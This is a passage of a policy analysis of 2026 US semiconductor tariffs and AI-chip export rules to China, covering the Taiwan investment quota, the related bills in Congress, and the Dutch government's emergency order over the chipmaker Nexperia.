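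Even an H200 is exempt if the importer intends it for one of seven uses in the United States: data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry or the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add others. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A "startup" can have revenue of more than $1 billion a year, because the proclamation uses a definition from securities law.

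The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as falling on chips not intended for use in the United States. The tariff therefore makes more sense as a charge on chips that pass through the country to foreign buyers, including the Chinese customers for whom BIS eased its licensing policy in the same week, than as a way to reduce American dependence on imports. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules this out, so the government can collect a quarter of a chip's import value before the chip goes to China. Because the tariff is a duty on imports, it avoids, at least in form, the constitutional objection to the government's 2025 request for 15 percent of Chinese sales.

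The tariff has had little effect on American AI companies. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but the tariff's narrow bands, which leave out the newest chips, must also have helped.

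The exemption may not last. The proclamation required Commerce to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July so that the President could decide whether to change the tariff. Commerce had not published the report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated that applying the 25 percent rate to data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association represents companies that run large data centres, so it has an interest in a high figure. A loss of that size would require a tariff on data-centre hardware in general, because ending the exemption without changing the present bands would affect only a few older chips.

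### The broader tariff

The proclamation allowed 180 days for negotiations, until mid-July. If they produced no agreement, the President could take other action. In August the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reported that the administration was preparing tariffs that could also cover servers, laptops and games consoles, with exemptions based on a company's investment in American chipmaking. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that on 2 September Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the planned policy "targeted" and "thoughtful". He said that companies that produced in the United States would pay nothing and that the rest should expect tariffs. On 26 November Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Washington had still not announced the rates.

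In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources* that an emergency-powers law the President had used for many other tariffs did not authorise them, which made Section 232 more important. The chip tariff remains in force because it doesn't rest on the emergency-powers law. The tariff reductions that the United States granted Taiwan on other goods in May don't rest on that law either; NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* attributes them to Section 232. The ruling doesn't settle whether Section 232 would support duties on every laptop with a chip inside.

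A long delay in setting the tariff has some advantages for the administration. Companies may promise investments to avoid a tariff that would be unpopular once it raised the price of phones and computers. But a company can't calculate how much a new fab would save in tariffs until it knows the rate, so it may prefer to wait before investing.

### From one-for-one to the Taiwan quota

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering a rule that would require chip companies to make as many chips in the United States as their customers imported. Companies that fell short over time would pay a tariff. A company that promised to build a new plant would receive credit for the promised output during construction. The January proclamation does not include this one-to-one ratio, and the plan remains a proposal.

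Counting chips would have been a crude way to measure production, because a power chip that costs a few cents would have counted the same as an AI accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A company could have met the target by making large numbers of the cheapest chips in America while importing the advanced ones, which the government most wants to make at home.

The memorandum that American and Taiwanese representatives signed on 15 January 2026 contains a similar idea. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, a Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 duties during an approved construction period, and pays a reduced rate on imports above that limit. Once the project is complete, the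 duty-free limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees.

The quota falls when the fab opens because the fab can then supply part of the market. Suppose a company plans a fab for 20,000 wafers a month. While building it, the company can import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free. Once the fab opens, the company can import 30,000 duty-free and make 20,000 in the United States, so its customers still get 50,000. The Taiwan terms therefore require only 40 percent of these wafers to be made in the United States, compared with half under the one-for-one plan.

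The two sides have agreed on the quota but have not put it into practice. Focus Taiwan reported at the signing that they had yet to settle the final rates and quotas. A broader trade agreement followed in February, and USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* repeats the promise of preferential treatment for chips and chipmaking equipment. That agreement needed review by Taiwan's legislature and had not entered into force when Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Products of Taiwan* described the May tariff reductions. Those reductions covered car parts, timber and some aircraft components, and the Taipei Times (2026) noted that they left out semiconductors.

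Cheng has tried to secure Taiwan's relief from a broader tariff before the tariff arrives. In June, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), she asked Washington to finish negotiating the quota and a list of exemptions first, and said that the later the tariff came, the better. 台灣大紀元's *232關稅尚未公布 鄭麗君：半導體配額內零關稅、無人機輸美全球最低* (2026) reported that in November she described Taiwan's terms as zero duty within the quota and no more than 15 percent above it.

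The table gives the status of each measure as of 6 December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| 25 percent tariff on chips in two narrow bands | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| One American chip for each imported chip | Reported proposal, not adopted |
| Duty-free quota for Taiwanese companies that build in America | Agreed, not in operation |
| Broader tariff on chips and products containing them | Threatened, no rate announced |
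| Tariff on chipmaking equipment | Threatened, no rate announced |

### Whether it is cheaper to pay or build

Suppose the broader tariff is set at 25 percent and a company imports $100 million of chips a year. It would owe $25 million a year. To avoid the tariff under Taiwan's ratios, it would need American capacity worth $40 million a year, assuming officials measure capacity by value. During construction, it could import 2.5 times that amount, or $100 million, tariff-free. After the plant opened, the company would make $40 million of chips there and import the other $60 million tariff-free.

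Suppose also that chips made in America cost 30 percent more than imported ones, after subsidies and with the cost of the plant included. Making $40 million of them would then cost an extra $12 million a year. Building would be cheaper than paying by $13 million a year, and it would remain cheaper until the extra cost of American production reached

$25 million ÷ $40 million = 62.5 percent

Under the one-for-one plan, the company would have to make $50 million of chips in America, so the break-even point would be lower, at 50 percent. The generous quota in the Taiwan agreement makes building more attractive because each American chip exempts more imports. The 15 percent ceiling on the duty makes building less attractive, because the company would owe only $15 million at that rate and would save $3 million a year by building.

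These comparisons assume that the tariff lasts as long as the fab. A President can end a Section 232 tariff by proclamation, while a company that has built a fab can't easily undo it. Ten years of American production at an extra $12 million a year would cost $120 million. The company would pay less than that in duty if the tariff ended soon enough:

| Tariff rate | Duty each year | How long the tariff must last for building to pay |
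|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | $15 million | 8 years |
| 25 percent | $25 million | 4.8 years |
| 300 percent | $300 million | About 5 months |

If the broader tariff began in January 2027 and the next President dropped it on taking office in January 2029, a company facing the 25 percent rate would have paid $50 million, less than half the cost of building. A company that expects this would do better to pay the tariff, or to announce a fab, import duty-free while it builds, and reconsider in 2029. The published terms don't mention requiring companies that abandon their plants to pay the duty they avoided. At 300 percent, the highest rate Trump has mentioned, even a short tariff would justify building, but few customers would pay four times the price while they waited for the fab.

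The example also ignores the size of a fab, which no company would build to make only $40 million of chips a year. An importer of this size would have to buy from a supplier such as TSMC that had earned a quota, and the terms don't specify how the supplier would divide its quota among customers. Many chips also enter the country inside servers or phones that another company assembled, and it is unclear whose quota would cover those.

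### Pressure on TSMC and the Korean memory makers

On 4 December 2026 Trump attended a groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, where the company announced another $100 billion of investment. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) gave a potential total of $365 billion for the site, while other reports put it at $265 billion. Trump warned afterwards that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026).

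TSMC had reasons to expand in the United States besides the tariff threat, including demand for AI chips and the tax credit's deadline at the end of 2026. The administration can cite the expansion as evidence that threats work, but the threat may have increased the sum TSMC was willing to announce without changing what it builds in the next few years.

Samsung and SK Hynix also face pressure under a second trade law, Section 301, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. The US Trade Representative has proposed Section 301 duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products. In its determination, the agency complains that two Korean companies hold more than 70 percent of the world market for DRAM and 51 percent for NAND flash. But the planned duties exclude semiconductors because Section 232 covers them (안, 2026). The Section 232 tariff now in force applies only to certain logic chips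 and products that contain them, so Korean memory chips sold on their own would be subject to neither duty for now. Korean exporters of unrelated goods would still pay a tariff that Washington justifies partly by the strength of the country's memory industry.

SK Hynix has lost its largest planned American project, partly because of US export controls. Its subsidiary Solidigm had intended to spend about $45 billion on two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York. SK Hynix wanted to expand its fab in Dalian, China, and use revenue from NAND sales to help pay for the New York fabs. It needed American equipment for Dalian, but the US government did not grant the export licences. Lee reports that Solidigm then dropped the New York project.

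This outcome follows from BIS's policy of not licensing equipment to expand foreign-owned fabs in China. Solidigm might have changed its plans anyway, since SK Hynix had postponed its stock market listing in October because of volatile markets. Even so, one part of the Commerce Department was threatening tariffs to obtain the kind of fab that the licences withheld by another part would have helped to finance. The $45 billion is more than Congress provided for all factory grants under the CHIPS Act.

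SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, with mass production planned for the second half of 2029. Whether it would qualify for tariff relief depends on how officials define production. If they count only wafers made in the United States, the plant would not qualify, even though AI accelerators need packaged memory as much as logic chips.

### Tariffs on chipmaking machines

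The January proclamation imposes no duty on chipmaking equipment, but it says that the President may consider "significant tariffs" on it. American fabs would pay them. Take a fab that costs $20 billion, and suppose that $14 billion of this goes on equipment and that half the equipment is imported. A 25 percent tariff would add

25% × $7 billion = $1.75 billion

to the cost of the fab. The median CHIPS award would give a fab of this size about $2.8 billion, so the tariff would take back more than 60 percent of the grant. If the company could include the duty in the cost on which it claims the 35 percent tax credit, the Treasury would return about $600 million of it. The government would then be taxing a machine and subsidising the tax.

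A fab in Taiwan or South Korea would not pay the American duty on its machines. Whether this would drive production abroad depends on the tariff on chips. Spread over ten years, a duty of $1.75 billion is $175 million a year, or 3.5 percent of sales for a fab that sells $5 billion of chips a year. That is much less than a 25 percent tariff on competing imports, so a broad chip tariff could outweigh the harm from an equipment tariff. If the government taxed equipment while most chips still entered duty-free, American fabs would be worse off.

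The case for an equipment tariff also varies by machine. A tariff on etching and deposition machines might move some orders to American suppliers such as Lam, partly making up for sales they have lost in China. EUV machines are available only from ASML, and a 25 percent duty would add $100 million to the price of its most expensive model. The duty would also add to Dutch resentment while Washington is pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML's sales to China.

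The administration wants to address the cost problem by exempting companies that help build the American supply chain. Commerce's proposed offset programme would reduce tariffs for companies that invest in chip production and parts of the supply chain, and the United States has promised Taiwan preferential treatment on equipment in their agreement. The industry association SEMI responded to the proclamation by supporting the administration's commitment to the American industry.

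An exemption would solve the problem for a company building a fab if it covered machines from every supplier country. But the main buyers of imported chipmaking machines in the United States are companies that make chips there. If the government exempted them all, almost nobody would pay the tariff, and toolmakers would have little reason to move production to the United States. If it exempted only new fabs, companies would pay more to replace worn-out machines in existing fabs.

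## Rules that put American buyers of AI chips first

On 15 January 2026, the day the 25 percent tariff on some AI chips took effect, BIS created a way for Nvidia and AMD to sell the same chips to China. To use it, an exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay its American customers' orders. The rule therefore puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, much as a rated order puts the Pentagon ahead of other customers. Unlike a rated order, though, it is only a condition on sales to China, so a company that doesn't sell there can ignore it.

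### Which chips qualify

Before January, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed denial of export licenses for all advanced AI chips going to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, the two chips the tariff targets, both qualify. Nvidia's B200, part of the newer Blackwell generation, is more than twice as powerful as the H200 and remains under a presumption of denial.

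The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, interprets this requirement as excluding chips designed only for export.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS would still presume denial for a shipment directly from there to China. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the chips have to enter the United States first, which lets the government collect the tariff on them. BIS also presumes denial for the foreign offices of Chinese companies. A Chinese company could get H200s for its data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Singapore. Morgan Lewis describes this as a way to stop buyers from evading the rules through other countries.

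ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Under Secretary Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### What the exporter must certify

Under the condition on American supply, an exporter may not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any American order, existing or new, for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including models other than the one being exported. For example, if shipping H200s to China would delay a Texas cloud company's B200s by a month, Nvidia would have to hold the Chinese shipment.

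The rule allows for "normal lead times" but doesn't define them. If a shortage lengthens the usual wait from six months to a year, an exporter could argue that a customer who waits a year has not been delayed. The condition could therefore weaken when American buyers need it most. It also gives them no priority over buyers in Germany or Saudi Arabia.

The exporter must also certify that making chips for China won't use capacity at foundries, which make chips for other companies, that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to prove because it depends on what would have happened without the export. The wording also covers other companies' products, so Nvidia would in principle have to know whether AMD or Apple wanted the same wafers. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep production forecasts and suggests using spare capacity to make the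 chips for China.

The other conditions concern the chips and their users. A laboratory that is headquartered in the United States and has no stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment there to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, and describe how the Chinese customer will screen anyone who rents computing time on them. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

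### The volume limit

BIS's introduction to the rule describes a limit on shipments: China and Macau may receive no more than half as many of a chip as American users have. The binding text measures computing power instead. For a single model the result is the same. Suppose American users have received 400,000 H200s, each with a total processing performance of about 15,800, since the chip went on sale:

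400,000 × 15,800 ÷ 2 = 3.16 billion

Dividing by 15,800 again gives a limit of 200,000 chips for China. If Nvidia has already sent 150,000, it can send another 50,000. If American users then buy 100,000 more, Nvidia could file a new application to send a further 50,000.

The binding text limits exports by computing power, which matters if an application includes several chip models. Under that limit, 100,000 American sales of a chip half as powerful as the H200 would support exports of at most 25,000 H200s. If the limit counted chips instead, the same sales would support 50,000, and a company could use American sales of a weak chip to justify exports of a strong one.

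The limit allows China at most one chip for every two that go to American users, so Americans get at least two-thirds of the chips that go to the two countries. Sales to the rest of the world don't count, so the limit guarantees Americans no particular share of total production. Morgan Lewis nonetheless describes it as reserving at least half of a chip's supply for the American market.

The limit also does not guarantee American buyers a share of current production, because it counts American sales since the chip's launch. In the example, Nvidia could make 200,000 more H200s this year and send every one to China without selling another in the United States. The limit is most generous for an older chip that Americans have bought in large numbers and no longer want. A chip sold only in China would have no allowance. The limit mainly keeps China's stock of a given chip below the American stock,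 while the conditions on delays and foundry capacity are meant to protect current supply.

### The GAIN AI Act

The idea of serving Americans first originated in Congress. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries of concern. According to a statement from Banks in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), the January rule included the proposal's main principles.

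Suppose Nvidia has 10,000 chips ready for a Chinese customer. The GAIN AI Act would have required it to offer them to Americans first, and a start-up that had never placed an order could have claimed some. The January rule lets Nvidia send all 10,000 to China as long as this doesn't interfere with existing American orders, so a start-up that hasn't already ordered has no claim to any of them.

Microsoft, one of the largest American buyers of AI chips, stood to benefit from the GAIN AI Act and supported it. Nvidia opposed the Act, saying that the company never deprived American customers to serve others and that the Act would therefore solve a problem that didn't exist. The Senate passed the Act as part of its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

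### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

Banks' next proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, has got further and is in the defence bill that negotiators released on 8 December 2026, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the text is based on its own June bill and the one the House passed in July. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text.

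The AI Overwatch Act would turn much of the January policy into law. It would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the President signed the bill at the end of December, the ban would last until about the end of June 2028. BIS issued the January rule without public consultation and could replace it the same way, but it couldn't lift a ban set by Congress. The President also couldn't offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks.

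For less advanced chips such as the H200, exporters now certify to BIS that American customers won't lose out on supply. Under the Act, the Commerce Department would have to certify this to Congress before approving licences. Officials would then share the blame for any shortage, which should make them more careful about accepting a company's forecasts. Commerce would also have to license exports individually instead of giving blanket approval. The House version of January 2026 would have required the department to notify Congress 30 days before approving any licence, according to Pillsbury.

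| | Who comes first | What must happen before an export | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | American customers with orders | The exporter certifies to BIS that no American order will suffer | In force |
| GAIN AI Act | Any willing American buyer | The seller offers the chips to Americans | Left out of the 2025 defence law |
| AI Overwatch Act | American users in general | Commerce certifies to Congress that American supply won't suffer | In the defence bill, not yet law |

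The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would require companies to track their chips. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 called for a way to verify each chip's location. The act would give American buyers no priority, but it could affect their supply because smuggled chips come out of the same production as legal ones. The conditions in the January rule don't prevent smuggling, since they apply only to exporters who seek a licence to sell to China.

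Tracking also can't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia or Thailand. McGuire said the defence bill would make Commerce require licences for such remote access, which BIS had already restricted in November.

### Whether exports to China leave fewer chips for Americans

All of these measures except the Chip Security Act are based on the assumption that each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American buyers. This is true if the chips for both markets need a component or production step that has no spare capacity. The H200 and the B200 compete closely for supply because TSMC makes both with versions of the same process and both use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory. An H200 contains one large logic die and six stacks of memory, while a B200 contains two logic dies of about that size and eight stacks.

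The table shows how many B200s Nvidia would give up by making 100,000 H200s for China, depending on which part is scarce.

| Scarce part | Amount in 100,000 H200s | B200s given up | Computing power given up for each unit China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| Memory stacks | 600,000 | 75,000 | 1.7 |

In a shortage, the world outside China would lose more computing power than China gained, especially if memory limited chip production. These are upper estimates of the American loss, because some of the B200s would have gone to other countries. The loss would also be smaller if the alternative to H200s were chips newer than the B200, because those use a later TSMC process and a wafer line can't simply switch between the two.

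Exports do not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers if the suppliers have spare capacity, or if Nvidia is selling old stock that no American wants. They also do little harm if American companies already have more chips than they can power, since extra chips would sit unused until more electricity was available.

Evidence from 2026 points to a shortage. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites a finding by S&P Global Market Intelligence that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory had all struggled to keep up with demand for AI. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected this spending to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion.

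The day before the January rule took effect, John Molenaar, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department that the global shortage of DRAM might make the rule's conditions hard to meet, according to Pillsbury. The rule bars exporters from diverting foundry capacity but doesn't mention memory or packaging. Its condition on delays would apply if H200s for China used memory that would otherwise have gone into Nvidia's own chips for American buyers, but not if the memory would have gone to AMD or a laptop maker.

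The rule also can't protect American buyers who never place an order. Chinese demand can raise chip prices until a university or small company decides not to buy. Because no order is delayed, the exporter's certification remains true even though an American user goes without the chips.

How much this mattered in 2026 depends on how many chips China bought. Exports of 100,000 H200s would have displaced the equivalent of about 1 percent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year, and a million would have displaced 8 to 13 percent. But *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported in January that David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200. If Chinese buyers kept refusing it, legal exports barely reduced the supply for American customers, however tight that supply was.

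### The argument over selling AI chips to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which is close to the principle behind the January rule. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of other outlets' reports, Huang also wanted China to have access to earlier generations of technology so that it would remain dependent on American infrastructure.

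This argument has some merit, because a Chinese company that writes its software for Nvidia's chips has less reason to help Huawei fix the problems with Huawei's chips. But dependence is useful to the United States only if it lasts, and Beijing has long been trying to end it. If Sacks was right about the H200, Beijing was prepared to turn down better chips to avoid relying on them. Or it might buy them only until Huawei could make enough, which would end the dependence before Washington could make much use of it.

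The strongest reason not to sell the chips is how much they could add to China's computing power. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so 880,000 of them would match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026. They would also bring China more than 5 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Making them would take the equivalent of 7 to 11 percent of Nvidia's output. China's gain would therefore affect the balance between the two countries far more than the loss to American buyers, and a rule that fully protected American supply would not limit that gain. Only the volume limit does, and it rises with American sales.

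Senators of both parties made the security argument at the hearing. Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and said that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Under the January rule, exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military use, but they depend on their Chinese customers for much of the information. China's strategy of Military-Civil Fusion makes that information harder to check.

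The hearing also covered whether Nvidia can keep track of its chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them there. Senators had questioned the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, and Huang said Nvidia was still investigating possible diversion. Nvidia has developed its own technology to detect smuggling, but he told the committee that no company could stop it alone. His point is a reasonable argument for the Chip Security Act, though it doesn't show that the Act's version of tracking would work.

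Opponents of the new laws warn about the cost to the industry. In November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called on Congress to pass a defence bill that would not harm American AI chipmakers (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Most of the public seems to accept some cost. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reports a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. The question didn't cover older chips such as the H200, which are the ones Nvidia may currently apply to sell.

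As with the toolmakers, a ban on sales to China costs Nvidia little while its suppliers are fully booked, but would cost it much more if demand elsewhere fell. Sales to China would then no longer leave American buyers short, and the only argument against them would be what China could do with the chips.

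## The Dutch emergency order over the chipmaker Nexperia

In September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to gain a veto over the business decisions of Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars. The act dates from the same period as the American emergency law that lets officials decide whose order a chipmaker fills first. The Dutch government wanted to stop Nexperia from moving its European production abroad. Four days after the government acted, China restricted exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in China, and some of Nexperia's customers soon had to stop production.

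### A Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes "legacy" chips, which perform basic functions in cars, telecoms equipment and household electronics. Vincent Karremans (2025), then economic affairs minister, gave parliament a timeline of the case in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*. Chinese investors bought Nexperia from the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2017, and the Chinese electronics company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019. Other governments grew wary of Nexperia. Britain made it sell a wafer fab in Wales, and Germany excluded it from subsidy programmes. In late 2023 Nexperia asked the Dutch economic affairs ministry to help it ease these concerns, and the two were still talking in September 2025.

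BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, citing a risk that goods would reach the Chinese military, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). The listing did not yet restrict Nexperia itself. But on 12 June 2025 American officials told the Dutch that it was "problematic" for Nexperia's Chinese owner, Zhang Xuezheng, to also be its chief executive. Minutes recording this later appeared in a court ruling and are quoted in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The officials added that Zhang would almost certainly have to go for Nexperia to qualify for an exemption, ABC 17 News reported.

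On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia after a short transition. Karremans issued his order the next day.

### What the 1952 Act allows

The original text, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), defines "goods" broadly enough to include patents as well as buildings and machines. A minister can forbid the holder of a good to alter, move or process it, or use it differently, without written permission. The minister can also demand specific changes or proper maintenance. Under the 1952 text, the state must compensate for any loss, and anyone who deliberately breaks an order risks up to two years in prison.

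The Act originally dealt with war and the threat of war, but its current wording refers to preparing for emergencies. Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) asked in *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* which emergency the minister, Karremans, had in mind. He answered that a serious threat to economic security could count. The emergency had to be conceivable, but no specific emergency had to be identified. This standard is easy to meet, since the loss of almost any important factory could conceivably lead to a shortage. The government has kept its legal advice secret, so outsiders can't tell how confident its lawyers were in this reading.

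The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year, according to *Government intervention*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe. Karremans said the state had not taken over the company. He also said that normal production and exports could continue, and had to, but the order is not known to have set a quantity or named a customer.

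| | Rated order under the DPA | Dutch order over Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| What officials decide | Which customer the supplier serves first | Which changes the company may make |
| Effect on output | None directly | Normal production must continue, with no known target |
| Losses | The supplier is protected from claims by delayed customers | The state owes compensation |
| Reach abroad | Doesn't bind foreign suppliers | Depends on the head office's control of foreign subsidiaries |

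The last difference proved important. *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers (Oualhadj and Karremans, 2025), records that the order could protect factories outside Europe because the Dutch holding company controlled them. The order therefore needed the cooperation of Nexperia's managers.

### From the order to the shortage

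On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the company. By 2 October the court had provisionally suspended Zhang. After a hearing on 6 and 7 October it upheld the suspension, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has lost its majority of votes.

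China's export measure, which took effect on 4 October, between the two rulings, required Nexperia's Chinese sites to have a licence to supply customers. Karremans reported in a letter of 19 November that slow and uncertain licensing had caused shortages and halted production at some companies (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). Carmakers were especially exposed because they did not hold large stocks.

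Talks between Washington and Beijing eased the dispute. On 1 November the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's exports resume as part of a wider trade deal, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule that month. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after Dutch officials held talks in Beijing. He said that China appeared to be granting licences and that his gesture would help the negotiations. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

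Supply did not return to normal immediately. Karremans said in a parliamentary debate on 4 December that China had not lifted its measure, although many companies had received licences (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*).

### The minister's reasons and Washington's role

Karremans justified the order by citing governance failures. He said that Zhang was moving money, patents and production capacity to a foreign company Zhang controlled outside the Nexperia group. He also said that Zhang's plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites, once enough knowledge had been transferred, were at an advanced stage. Karremans told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 14 October that he had not consulted any other country or acted on instructions from one.

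He kept much of his evidence secret, saying that describing it could endanger sources. The court records offer some independent support. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch Nexperia takeover saga partly driven by CEO misappropriating USD200 million* describes an allegation that Zhang had Nexperia order far more wafers than it needed to help another of his businesses. Nexperia needed less than $100 million worth. Zhang allegedly dismissed financial officers who objected.

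In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia because it found valid reasons to doubt that the company had been properly run. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and there were signs that Zhang had limited the powers of European managers. The court cannot make a finding of mismanagement until there has been an investigation. It said its ruling did not concern the minister's order.

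Critics thought that governance alone could not explain the timing. Morgan Lewis presents the case as one of American pressure, in which Washington wanted Zhang replaced, he declined to resign, and the ministry then intervened. In the December debate, Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt said it was almost unimaginable that the United States had not been actively involved.

The dates don't establish whether the Affiliates Rule prompted the order. The order came a day after the rule, but the ministry had received its first reports about Zhang on 18 September, and Karremans had decided in principle on 25 September, before BIS issued the rule. But the ministry had known since June that such a rule might come. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) acknowledges that the government also wanted Nexperia to be exempt from it.

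The published documents show that the US government wanted Zhang replaced and that the Dutch government knew this. They don't show that the US government asked for the order. The court, not the order, removed Zhang, at the request of Nexperia's own directors. The Dutch government described the court case as completely separate from the order. The two were legally separate, but the Dutch state joined the case and supported the directors, partly because suspending Zhang would make the order easier to carry out.

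The two explanations also overlap. The court found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". If so, American pressure helped cause the conduct that Karremans cited, even if nobody in Washington asked him to act. Zhang's lawyers described his conduct more favorably, telling the court that he was trying to guide the company through geopolitical trouble (AM 920 The Answer's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* reports the hearing).

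Some members of parliament accepted the minister's reasons but thought he had acted too soon. Van der Lee, of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, argued that Karremans should have waited for the court, which suspended Zhang within two days. Karremans replied that he had not known whether the directors would go to court, and that the court protects the company's interests, which may differ from the public's. This is a good defence of issuing the order, but a weaker one of keeping it in force for seven weeks. Karremans himself said that the order had led to China's countermeasure. But China acted after both the order and Zhang's suspension, so it might have retaliated even if the minister had waited.

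### Wafers in Europe, packaging in China

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to packaging plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, China, the head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global in *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

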